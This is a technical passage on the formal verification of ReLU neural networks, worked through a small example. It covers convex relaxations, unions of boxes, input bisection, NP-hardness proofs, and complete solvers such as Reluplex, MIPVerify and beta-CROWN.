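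They then measured how much the best possible relaxation would gain. For every hidden neuron they solved linear programs to get the tightest l and u, and then solved further programs for the class scores. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The next table gives results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong for some allowed perturbation. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit gives a range containing the true value, and the last two columns give the upper bounds that each relaxation could prove.

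| Training | ε | True robust error | Triangle program | Fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With the dual method | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| With the dual method | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

In the third row, solving the relaxation to the optimum lowers the upper bound on the error by about 10 percentage points, but the bound is still at least 27 points above the true error. The images that account for this gap are all robust, but no method in the family can prove it. The gap nearly vanishes for networks trained with a relaxation, though their true error at ε = 0.3 is high.

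A second experiment estimated the largest perturbation to which a network is robust. On digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxations could prove. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. These figures come from only ten images per dataset, and the attack may have missed smaller perturbations, so part of the gap may not be due to the relaxations. Missed attacks can explain less of the gap in the table, which includes results from an exact solver.

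### Using more of a neuron's inputs

The triangle treats a neuron as a function of one number, h. But h is itself a sum of several inputs, and one can relax the neuron as a function of all of them. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the tightest such relaxation when the inputs lie in a box. In the running example it includes the inequalities

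ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

Both inequalities can be checked by cases. If the first neuron is active, its inequality reduces to x1 ≤ 1, and if it is inactive, to 0 ≤ 1 + x2. Adding the two neurons' inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which is exact and proves the specification, although each inequality concerns a single neuron.

A neuron may need exponentially many of these inequalities, so the solver adds one only when the current solution violates it. On a public set of benchmark networks, a fast algorithm that propagates the new bounds proved more cases than the best method limited by the barrier could. The relaxation still assumes that a neuron's inputs fill a box, which is true in the first layer but usually false in later ones.

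### Relaxing several neurons together

Another way past the barrier is to enclose a group of neurons in one convex set. According to Mao and colleagues, the first method of this kind, k-ReLU, considers up to k unstable neurons of a layer at a time. The verifier kPoly uses this method. In the running example with k = 2, there are four combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each gives a polyhedron in h1, h2, a1 and a2. Every point in the smallest convex set containing these four polyhedra satisfies a1 + a2 ≤ 2.

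This works only if the method uses a constraint that relates the group's inputs to each other. Here it needs h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which follows from h1 + h2 = 2·x1. If it used only the bounds [−2, 2] on each of h1 and h2, both could be 2 at once, and the joint relaxation would be no tighter than two separate triangles.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the group size k. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each group of k has up to 2ᵏ cases to enclose. Practical tools therefore have to use only some of the groups, and PRIMA, a verifier from 2022, computes approximate convex hulls instead of exact ones.

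Considering only unstable neurons can also lose precision. The network y + ReLU(x − y), which computes the larger of x and y, has one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle for every k and gives the same loose upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square. Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation that also includes the stable neuron y gives the exact bound of 1. They count this as a multi-neuron relaxation, though it uses the kind of inequality that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call single-neuron.

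### Semidefinite programs

One can also write ReLU without any case distinction. The output a equals ReLU(h) exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h and a(a − h) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program can't handle. In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied a semidefinite relaxation to ReLU networks. It introduces a new variable for every product and arranges these variables in a matrix. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of true products is, but its entries no longer have to come from a single point. In effect, the equations only have to hold on average over a mixture of points.

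The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Let d = a1 − a2. Adding the two product equations and rearranging gives

(y − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

So y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, which is just enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. The relaxation can't give a tighter bound, because an equal mixture of two points with x1 = 1, x2 = ±1, d = x2 and y = 1 + √2 satisfies every equation on average.

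The matrix has a row for every input and every neuron, and one more for the constants. For 784 pixels and 1,000 hidden neurons, it has about 1.6 million distinct entries, all linked by one constraint. Salman and colleagues place this method outside their framework, so their barrier does not apply to it, but they say it is unclear how to extend the method to operations such as max-pooling.

### Can a convex relaxation be complete?

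Relaxing two neurons together solves the running example, but no group size is large enough to solve every network. In the earlier example from Mao and colleagues, every layer-by-layer relaxation misses the true minimum. Constraints that span a fixed share of the layers, even 99% of them, can't guarantee exact bounds either. The proof takes a network that layer-by-layer relaxation can't bound exactly and inserts layers that copy their input, until no constraint reaches from the first half to the second. The same result holds for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

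The proof rewrites the network so that a layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact. This rewriting clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, which must already be known, so it doesn't give a verification method.

Splitting the input set is a more practical remedy. The best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any part of the input whose image stays convex in every layer. In the running example, the whole square maps to a triangle of hidden values, which is convex, so one part is enough. A method that relaxes each neuron separately and splits until every neuron is stable needs all four cases. Mao and colleagues prove that the layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case, and that for one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. But bounding each part takes much more computation, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work.

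The table compares the domains and relaxations on the running example, where the exact range of y is [0, 2]. "Exact operations" are those that add no points to the set a method already has.

| Method | Shape | Exact operations | Main cost | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | an interval per neuron | ReLU | two numbers per neuron | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | centre and shared noise terms | affine maps | one coefficient per input and unstable neuron | [−1, 3] |
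| DeepPoly | one line above and one below each neuron | affine maps | back-substitution for every neuron | [0, 3] |
| Triangle relaxation, or one star set | polyhedron with three sides per unstable neuron | affine maps, linear cuts | a linear program per bound | [0, 3] |
| Semidefinite relaxation | matrix of products | affine maps | a matrix over all inputs and neurons | [0, 2.42] |
| Tightened single-neuron relaxation | polyhedron over each neuron's inputs | affine maps | up to exponentially many inequalities | [0, 2] |
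| Both neurons together (k = 2) | joint polyhedron | affine maps | up to 2ᵏ cases per group | [0, 2] |
| Split star sets | union of polyhedra | affine maps, linear cuts, ReLU | up to 2ⁿ sets | [0, 2] |

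## Unions of boxes and splitting the input

In the running example, IBP's box for the hidden values z1 and z2 contains the corner (2, 2), where z1 + z2 = 4, although the true values all lie in the triangle z1 + z2 ≤ 2. Four smaller boxes cover the triangle without containing that corner.

| z1 | z2 | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 2] | 2.5 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | 2.5 |
| [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | 2.5 |
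| [0, 2] | [0, 0.5] | 2.5 |

A verifier that had these four boxes could prove y ≤ 2.5.

Their union looks like a staircase. It contains (0.5, 2) and (1, 1.5) but not the point halfway between them, so it isn't convex, and no zonotope or polyhedron can describe it exactly. It can also express conditions that no single box can, such as "if z1 is above 1.5, then z2 is at most 0.5".

Each box in a union has sides parallel to the axes, so a union can only approximate a slanted edge. A staircase of n equal steps gives the bound 2 + 2/n. Adding steps always lowers this bound, so there is no best union of boxes around the triangle. Gange, Navas and colleagues (2021) make the same point about the condition 0 ≤ x < y in *Disjunctive Interval Analysis*.

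### The Boxes domain

Gurfinkel and Chaki (2010), in *Boxes*, designed their domain of finite unions for analysing ordinary programs. Each element is a Boolean formula built from bounds on single variables. Without the lower bounds of 0, the formula for the staircase is

(z1 ≤ 0.5 and z2 ≤ 2) or (z1 ≤ 1 and z2 ≤ 1.5) or (z1 ≤ 1.5 and z2 ≤ 1) or (z1 ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 0.5).

The program stores this formula as a linear decision diagram (LDD), a data structure that Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman had introduced a year earlier in *Decision Diagrams for Linear Arithmetic* (2009). Each node of an LDD is a test with a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and every path ends in true or false. The diagram for the staircase starts with z1 ≤ 0.5. On the "yes" branch, only the test z2 ≤ 2 remains. The "no" branch continues with z1 ≤ 1, then z1 ≤ 1.5 and so on. Stronger tests come first, so a "yes" to z1 ≤ 0.5 makes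 the test z1 ≤ 1 unnecessary.

LDDs save space by storing identical parts only once. If each of 20 variables lies in [−2, −1] or [1, 2], a list needs 2²⁰ boxes, more than a million, while an LDD needs four tests per variable, or 80 in total. But Gurfinkel and Chaki note that for some sets the list is exponentially smaller than the LDD.

The join of two elements is their union, and the meet is their intersection. This join is exact, unlike the join of single intervals, and so are the meet, the complement and the test for whether one union contains another. A program that keeps plain lists and compares them box by box can miss that [0, 2) is covered by [0, 1) and [1, 2) together, because neither contains it alone.

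The domain also needs widening to handle loops. Suppose successive passes through a loop give the sets x < 0, x < 1, x < 2 and so on. Taking unions would never end. When the set grows from x < 0 to x < 1, the segment x ≥ 0, which was outside the set, splits into [0, 1), now inside, and x ≥ 1, still outside. The outside part could keep shrinking forever, so widening gives it the value of its neighbour, which puts it inside the set. The result is the set of all numbers, and the analysis stops. Widening can enlarge the set more than necessary. In one of Gurfinkel and Chaki's examples, the old and new sets have the same smallest enclosing box, but the widened set extends beyond it.

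Gange and colleagues replaced LDDs with range decision diagrams, in which each node represents a variable and each branch a range of its values. The main improvement is more precise arithmetic. Suppose x and y are integers, and either x is between −20 and −10 and y is between −10 and −5, or x is between 5 and 10 and y is between 10 and 20. In both cases x · y lies between 50 and 200. The LDD version can't handle multiplication, so it first merges the two cases into one box and gets a range from −400 to 200. Range decision diagrams keep the cases separate and get the exact range. In the worst case, such an operation takes time exponential in the size of the diagram.

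Both versions were tested on C programs. Gurfinkel and Chaki ran their analyser on 5,727 functions from open-source software, with a limit of one minute each. It finished 99.8% of them with single boxes, 87.9% with unions in LDDs and 14.2% with unions in plain lists. Gange and colleagues proved 392 of 628 assertions with single intervals, 494 or 497 with LDDs, depending on the order of the variables, and 510 with range decision diagrams.

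Neither design was intended for neural networks, and applying them to networks would probably be awkward. A neuron usually adds up hundreds of other variables, but according to Gange and colleagues, the LDD library accepts only assignments that compute one variable from a single other one. Their analyser first uses intervals to simplify any other assignment.

### Bounded powersets, and where to cut

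AI2's bounded powersets are a simpler way to use unions. Limiting the number of boxes caps the computation, but merging two boxes into the smallest box around both can make the bounds too loose to prove the property. Merging any two of the four boxes in the staircase raises the bound on y to at least 3.

In the running example, the split has to be in the input, because IBP loses the relation between the two neurons at the first layer. After that layer, IBP has the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. AI2's splits at each ReLU don't help when used with boxes, because the quarter in which both values are positive still contains (2, 2). Cutting the box more finely doesn't help either, since one of the pieces must contain (2, 2).

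### Cutting the input box

Input splitting, or input bisection, repeats IBP on smaller and smaller pieces of the input box:

1. Start a list that contains only the whole input box.
2. Take a box from the list and pass it through the network.
3. If the resulting bounds prove the specification on this box, discard it. If they show that every input in it violates the specification, stop and report a violation.
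4. Otherwise cut the box in half along one input and add both halves to the list.
5. When the list is empty, the specification is proven.

The method is sound because the pieces cover the input box and IBP is sound on each of them. It usually also helps to run the network on one point of every open piece, such as its centre, because a single counterexample disproves the specification.

In the running example, let x2 lie in a piece [a, a + w] and leave x1 in [−1, 1]. The first hidden neuron is at most 1 + a + w and the second at most 1 − a, so

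y ≤ (1 + a + w) + (1 − a) = 2 + w.

The position a cancels, so every piece of width w has the same bound. Four pieces of width 0.5 therefore give the bound y ≤ 2.5, and their hidden boxes are the same four boxes as in the staircase.

Splitting x1 instead doesn't lower the overall bound. If x1 lies in [c, d] and x2 keeps its full range, each neuron is at most d + 1, so y ≤ 2(d + 1). The pieces further left get tighter bounds, but the rightmost piece always has d = 1, so its bound is still 4.

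| Number of pieces | Worst bound, cutting x2 | Worst bound, cutting x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 4 |
| n | 2 + 2/n | 4 |

IBP's error comes from setting x2 to 1 in one neuron and to −1 in the other. Only splitting the range of x2 brings those two values closer together.

### Choosing which input to cut

The simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. On the running example, if ties go to x1, this takes seven pieces instead of four. The first cut is enough to prove the left half, but the right half then needs cuts in both directions. The rule also depends on units, so one should rescale the inputs first. In φ3, the ACAS Xu specification from the first section, the distance to the intruder spans 300 feet and the direction to it spans 0.12 radians. In raw units, the rule would halve the distance range twelve times before it first cut the direction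 range.

A second rule is to test each possible cut with a fast method and pick the most promising. Boetius and colleagues use a variant called BaBSB, which bounds both halves with IBP and scores the cut by the better half. The program then bounds the pieces from the chosen cut with CROWN, which is tighter. On the running example, cutting x1 leaves halves with upper bounds of 2 and 4, while cutting x2 leaves 3 and 3, so the program cuts x1 first. If it scored cuts by the worse half, it would cut x2 first and find the proof with four pieces.

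The best cut also depends on the method that bounds the pieces. BaBSB first cuts x1, which is wasteful with IBP but the better choice with CROWN's linear bounds, where a single cut at x1 = 1/3 is enough. On the right-hand piece, the cut raises the lower end of each neuron's input, which brings the upper line closer to the ReLU. Both inputs then lie in [−2/3, 2], and the upper lines add up to 1.5·x1 + 1, which is at most 2.5. On the left-hand piece, the bound is below 1.9.

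A rule that chooses cuts by score can repeatedly fail to split an input that matters. Boetius and colleagues found that BaBSB worked best in practice, but their proof that the bounds converge doesn't cover it. They therefore propose a mixed rule that cuts the longest edge at every k-th level and uses BaBSB otherwise. The proof covers this rule, which performed about as well as BaBSB.

### Why the bounds converge

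A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K such that moving each input by at most δ moves the output by at most Kδ. ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous, and the widths of IBP's intervals are bounded in a similar way. An affine layer multiplies the largest radius by at most the largest row sum of |W|, and ReLU never widens an interval. So if K is the product of these largest row sums over all layers, a piece whose longest edge is w has an output interval at most Kw wide.

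That interval contains at least one true output, so its upper end is at most Kw above the true maximum. Now suppose that the specification is y ≤ c and the true maximum is c − m, with a margin m > 0. IBP then proves every piece whose edges are no longer than

w = m/K.

In the running example, both layers have row sums of 2, so K = 4, and the margin is 0.5. The formula guarantees success for w = 0.125, which splits each input into 16 intervals, for 256 pieces in total. Four pieces are enough if we cut only x2, so the guarantee can be very pessimistic. It becomes more pessimistic with depth because the row sums multiply. A three-layer network with row sums of 10 has K = 1,000.

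The same argument works for any bounding method whose output interval shrinks to a point as the input box does. Boetius and colleagues call such bounds convergent and prove that CROWN's bounds are too.

### The number of inputs

If the input box has d edges of length E, a uniform grid contains about (EK/m)ᵈ such pieces. Halving the edges of every piece halves the guaranteed error but multiplies the number of pieces by 2ᵈ. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the factor is 32. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, it is about 10²³⁶, so a verifier can't halve the range of every pixel even once.

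Bisection usually needs far fewer pieces than a uniform grid because it stops cutting wherever the output is well below the limit. It also avoids many cuts if only a few inputs matter and the splitting rule finds them. Still, it works best with few inputs. In the rotation experiment described earlier, 220 pieces were enough because the allowed images depended mainly on one number, the angle. Boetius and colleagues tested their method, which estimates how likely a network is to satisfy a condition, on problems with at most eight inputs. On their hardest benchmark, it solved seven of eight instances within an hour on a desktop computer without a GPU.

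### When there is no margin

The specification y ≤ 2 is true for the running example, but no finite number of cuts lets IBP prove it. The network outputs 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1. However we divide the input square into finitely many boxes, at least one of them shares a segment of that edge with positive length, say from x2 = a to x2 = b. On this box IBP bounds the first neuron by 1 + b and the second by 1 − a, so its bound on y is

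2 + (b − a) > 2.

The procedure never returns an answer. After 20 rounds of halving x2, there are more than a million pieces and the bound is about 2.000002.

Linear bounds confine the problem to two corners but don't remove it. Along most of the edge, both neurons are active throughout any small enough piece, so the bound is exactly 2. At the corner (1, 1), however, the second neuron switches between active and inactive within the piece. If the piece has width u in x1 and w in x2, the linear bound is at least 2 + uw/(u + w), which is above 2 for every piece of positive size.

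A positive margin therefore guarantees that box splitting proves a true specification, as long as the rule for choosing cuts eventually shrinks every edge of every open piece. A margin isn't always necessary, however. The statement y ≥ 0 has no margin either, because the output reaches 0, but IBP proves it in one pass without any cuts.

For a false specification, the procedure ends if some allowed input breaks the limit by a positive amount. By continuity, all inputs in some small box also break it, and the IBP bounds eventually show this for a piece inside that box. For y ≤ 1.9, pieces that contain inputs on both sides of the limit always stay open, so a program that always cuts the newest piece could keep cutting such pieces forever. Cutting the oldest piece first avoids this. Testing the centre of each piece finds a violation much sooner. After five halvings of x1 towards the right, the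 centre is (0.96875, 0), where the output is 1.9375, above the limit.

Boetius and colleagues define a complete verifier as one that reaches a verdict for every network in finite time, and they describe bisection with interval bounds as complete without qualification. With real-valued inputs, however, bisection never reaches a verdict on y ≤ 2. Their completeness theorem, which is about probabilities, does exclude the case of exact equality. They call this a mild restriction because one can always tighten the condition slightly. But tightening y ≤ 2 to y ≤ 1.999 makes it false, so the procedure would return a "counterexample" that satisfies the original specification. Loosening it to y ≤ 2.001 gives a proof, with 2,000 pieces along x2, but of a weaker statement.

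This difficulty doesn't arise when every input variable has finitely many possible values, such as a person's age in years or their occupation. Repeated cutting then eventually reduces each box to a single point, where IBP is exact. For continuous inputs, a verifier can instead split on the signs of the neurons. This proves y ≤ 2 in the four cases worked out at the start.

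## Complete solvers: SMT, integer programming and branch and bound

If we fix which neurons of a ReLU network are active, the network becomes a single affine function, and a linear program can decide exactly whether the specification holds. Complete solvers search through the combinations of active and inactive neurons. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2·10⁹⁰, so a solver is useful only if it can rule out most of them in large groups.

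### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues stated in the Reluplex paper that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an allowed input whose output satisfies given linear inequalities. A verifier uses these inequalities to describe a counterexample. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time for every network.

To prove this, they translated a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. As in the hardness proof for tight boxes, 1 stands for true, 0 for false and 1 − c for "not C", so the whole clause becomes

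1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

This is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of the clauses' values, so with m clauses the output is m exactly when all of them are true.

But the inputs are real numbers, so the proof has to exclude values such as 0.5. For each input x, Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a small ε, and claimed that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that x = 0.5 also meets the requirement, because the sum is then 0. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true. The query in the original construction therefore has a solution even when no assignment satisfies the formula.

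Sälzer and Lange instead compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which takes two ReLUs, and require it to be 0. That is true only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also found a version with one hidden layer. For k variables in [0, 1], let

y = Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the three terms of clause j),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The first sum is at most k/2 and reaches k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second is then 0 only if every clause is true. So y reaches k/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The problem also stays NP-hard, in deeper networks, if all weights and constants come from a set of three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

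NP-completeness also requires every "yes" answer to have a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself, but they did not show that one with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange used a list of which neurons are active. Given this list, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with few digits. This fact also fills the gap in the original proof. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, because the problem takes polynomial time when that number is fixed, however many inputs there are.

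These certificates exist only for violations. No known method gives a short certificate for every true specification, and a complete solver's proof may consist of exponentially many cases.

### Reluplex and Marabou

The simplex method solves linear programs by keeping a set of equations and an assignment of values that satisfies them. It changes the values step by step until every variable is within its bounds. Reluplex extends this method to ReLUs by giving each neuron two variables, h for its input and a for its output. It lets a differ from ReLU(h) and repairs the difference later.

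Suppose somebody claims that the output of the running example is always below 1.5. The program looks for a counterexample with y ≥ 1.5, and one possible run is:

1. All variables start at 0, so y is too small. Set y to 1.5 and, to keep y = a1 + a2, set a1 to 1.5.
2. Now a1 doesn't match h1, which is still 0. Set h1 to 1.5. Since h1 = x1 + x2 and x1 can't exceed 1, this gives x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.
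3. It follows that h2 = x1 − x2 = 0.5, but a2 is still 0. Set a2 to 0.5, which raises y to 2.
4. Every equation, bound and ReLU now holds, so (1, 0.5) is a counterexample.

The run never had to consider the active and inactive cases separately. If the program has to repair the same neuron too often, it splits the problem into two cases, h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs after some experiments.

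Splitting is practical because each split tightens other bounds. Reluplex bounds variables with the same interval rule that IBP uses for affine layers, but the simplex method keeps rewriting its equations, which can cancel variables. With both neurons of the running example active, an equation can become y = 2·x1, and the interval rule then gives y ≤ 2. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds determined whether each of the others was active.

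When bounds contradict each other, the program also works out which split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, the program can undo the last three at once without trying their other cases.

These results date from 2017 and are now of historical interest. On eight simple queries with counterexamples, Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three within the four-hour limit, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Proofs took longer. For φ3, the specification about an intruder straight ahead, Reluplex took 7.8 hours for 42 networks, or about 11 minutes each. For φ6, which concerns a single network, it took 50 hours and 548,496 splits.

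Larger input boxes took much longer to verify. Around one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. In the 2026 competition, the ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 queries and a total time limit of six hours, or about two minutes per query.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appeared in 2019. Like Reluplex, it tries to repair neurons before splitting them. It also handles piecewise linear functions other than ReLU, tightens bounds with symbolic propagation and can divide the input box among several processors.

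### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Optimisers for such programs existed long before neural network verification, so one can write the network as a mixed-integer program and leave the search to them. For an unstable neuron with input h in [l, u] and output a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0

a ≥ h

a ≤ u·δ

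a ≤ h − l·(1 − δ)

δ = 0 or 1.

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a = h, and the first then requires h ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third force a = 0, and the second requires h ≤ 0. So δ indicates whether the neuron is active. A stable neuron needs no δ, because a single equation describes it.

The optimiser begins by letting every δ take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the constraints into the triangle relaxation, whose size depends on l and u. IBP is the simplest way to compute these constants. In the running example, it gives l = −2 and u = 2, and the relaxed bound on y is 3. Using −M and M instead, for some larger M, keeps the constraints correct but raises the relaxed bound to 1 + M, which is 11 when M = 10. The true maximum is still 2, but the optimiser has to rely more on trying values of δ to bring the bound down to it.

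Constants that are too small are worse, because they exclude real behaviour of the network. With M = 0.5, the program would compute a maximum of 1 for y and "prove" the false specification y ≤ 1.9. The solver is therefore sound only if the bounds are sound. An early tool, NSVerify, took one such constant as input. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes MIPVerify as a direct extension of NSVerify that computes the bounds first.

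*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presented MIPVerify, which first bounds each neuron with IBP. It then solves linear programs to get tighter bounds only for neurons that IBP doesn't show to be stable, and never in the first layer, where IBP is already exact.

One of their experiments shows how much the bounds matter. They tested a digit classifier with perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, then repeated the test with bounds that had to hold for every possible image, not just those near the image being tested.

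| | Bounds for nearby images | Bounds for all images |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to solve the integer program | 0.08 s | 56.47 s |
| Average number of cases explored | 1.91 | 649.63 |
| Median number of cases explored | 0 | 65 |
| Share of images that timed out | 0 | 0.47% |

With the tighter bounds, the optimiser explored no cases for at least half of the images. It took 0.08 seconds on average, while computing the bounds, which is the incomplete part of the method, took 3.44 seconds.

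MIPVerify was the first tool to compute a digit classifier's exact error rate on test images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. For one network, it found that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of the images, and it proved the network robust on the rest. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs and found the smallest successful perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. This seems to contradict Gurobi's poor results in the Reluplex paper. The two papers used different tasks, but much of the difference presumably comes from MIPVerify's tighter constants and its removal of stable neurons before the search.

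The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of unstable neurons, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. That paper introduces BaVerLy, which tries to save work by verifying the neighbourhoods of several inputs in a single integer program. BaVerLy separately checks any neighbourhood that might not be robust.

### Branch and bound

An optimiser for integer programs doesn't use the fact that its constraints describe a neural network. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, asked how much a specialised solver could gain by using it. They showed that many earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, are forms of branch and bound. Like input bisection, this procedure bounds a case, discards it if the bound proves the specification, and otherwise looks for a counterexample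 in it and splits it.

Solvers differ in how they bound a case, what they split and which case they take next. A solver can split the input box or split on a neuron. Splitting on a neuron gives one case where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive.

The procedure needs a single output to bound, so Bunel and colleagues add layers that compute the specification. An "or" between two inequalities becomes a maximum and an "and" becomes a minimum, so every specification built from linear inequalities reduces to the sign of one number.

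In the running example, the linear bound on the whole box is 3. Neuron splitting then works as follows:

- If the first neuron is inactive, y = ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 2. This case needs no further split.
- If the first neuron is active, y = x1 + x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The upper line for the second neuron gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is still 3 at the corner (1, 1), so the solver splits on the second neuron.
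- If both are active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

Three final cases therefore prove y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. Input splitting can't prove this bound however many pieces it uses, although it can be faster when the specification has a margin.

| Method | Final cases for y ≤ 2.5 | Final cases for y ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, splitting inputs | 4 | never finishes |
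| Linear bounds, splitting inputs | 2 | never finishes |
| Linear bounds, splitting neurons | 3 | 3 |

On real networks, the better kind of split depends mostly on the number of inputs. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu networks, which have only five. For image classifiers, splitting neurons works better, because fixing a neuron in an early layer can tighten the bounds of many later ones. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once.

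Solving time also depends on which neuron the solver splits. Bounding both cases for every candidate to find the best one is slow in a large network, which has thousands of candidates. Bunel and colleagues developed a rule that uses the network's structure to choose a neuron and takes little compute. It worked on convolutional networks where earlier methods often failed. In some tests, their solvers were almost 100 times faster than the previous best.

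### Putting the splits into linear bounds

Bunel and colleagues bounded cases by solving linear programs, and they noted that these become a bottleneck as networks grow. Linear bound propagation is much faster, especially on a GPU, but in its basic form it can't use everything that a split reveals. Consider a network with the first hidden neuron of the running example:

f = x1 + x2 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

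The function f equals −|x1 + x2|, so its maximum is 0. If the neuron is inactive, f = x1 + x2, which has a maximum of 2 on the box. In this case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 also holds, which would lower the bound to 0. But this condition doesn't narrow the range of either input, since x1 can still be 1 if x2 is −1. A method that uses only the box gets a bound of 2 in both cases, so the split doesn't improve the bound.

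Beta-CROWN solves this by adding a multiple of the condition to the formula. In the inactive case, −(x1 + x2) is never negative, so for every β ≥ 0

f ≤ x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2) ≤ 2·|1 − β|.

Every β gives a sound bound, and β = 1 gives the exact maximum, which is 0. The active case works the same way with the opposite sign. In a deep network, each split neuron gets its own β, and the program improves all of them, together with the slopes α of alpha-CROWN, by gradient ascent. With the bounds of the hidden neurons held fixed, the best values give the same result as a linear program that includes the split conditions. The program can also compute bounds for many cases in parallel.

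Cutting planes tighten the relaxation further. A cutting plane is an inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. In the running example, the cutting plane a1 + a2 ≤ 2 excludes the relaxed solution in which both neurons output 1.5. GCP-CROWN extends beta-CROWN to arbitrary cutting planes by giving each one a multiplier like β. It can take these inequalities from an integer programming solver, which routinely generates them.

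BICCOS derives its cutting planes from the search itself. Suppose that the solver has proven the case in which neurons 1 and 4 are active and neuron 7 is inactive. Any counterexample must then differ in at least one of these three neurons, which the binary variables express as

δ1 + δ4 + (1 − δ7) ≤ 2.

This inequality applies to all the remaining cases. BICCOS also checks whether the proof still works with fewer neurons fixed, because a shorter inequality rules out more cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques. Ladner and colleagues report that, for smaller networks, it can also pass the bounds from α-CROWN to an integer program.

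NeuralSAT also uses finished cases to narrow its search, as SAT solvers do. Much of the speed of SAT solvers, which decide formulas such as those in 3-SAT, comes from learning new clauses from failed attempts. NeuralSAT assigns a true-or-false variable to each neuron and uses a SAT-style search to choose which neurons are active. A second component computes bounds on the network to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is, NeuralSAT learns a clause that stops the search from trying the responsible combination again. For example, if no counterexample is possible with neurons 1 and 4 active and neuron 7 inactive, the clause is "neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 4 is inactive, or neuron 7 is active".

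### Why neuron splitting ends

Suppose a ReLU network has n unstable neurons, the allowed inputs form a box, and the specification consists of linear inequalities. Each split fixes one more neuron, so after at most n successive splits no unstable neurons are left. The network is then affine on the part of the box where the split conditions hold. A linear program finds the exact maximum on this set or shows that the set is empty. There are at most 2ⁿ final cases, so the procedure ends with a correct verdict, even if the specification holds with no margin.

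The argument depends on solving the final cases exactly. If a solver used plain boxes for them, the case in which both neurons of the running example are active would still have the bound 2 + 2 = 4, with no neuron left to split. Linear bounds that ignore the split conditions can also leave a fully split case undecided, as with f above. The solver in *Fast and Complete*, which introduced alpha-CROWN before beta-CROWN existed, therefore falls back on linear programs when this happens. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, which most of these solvers don't use.

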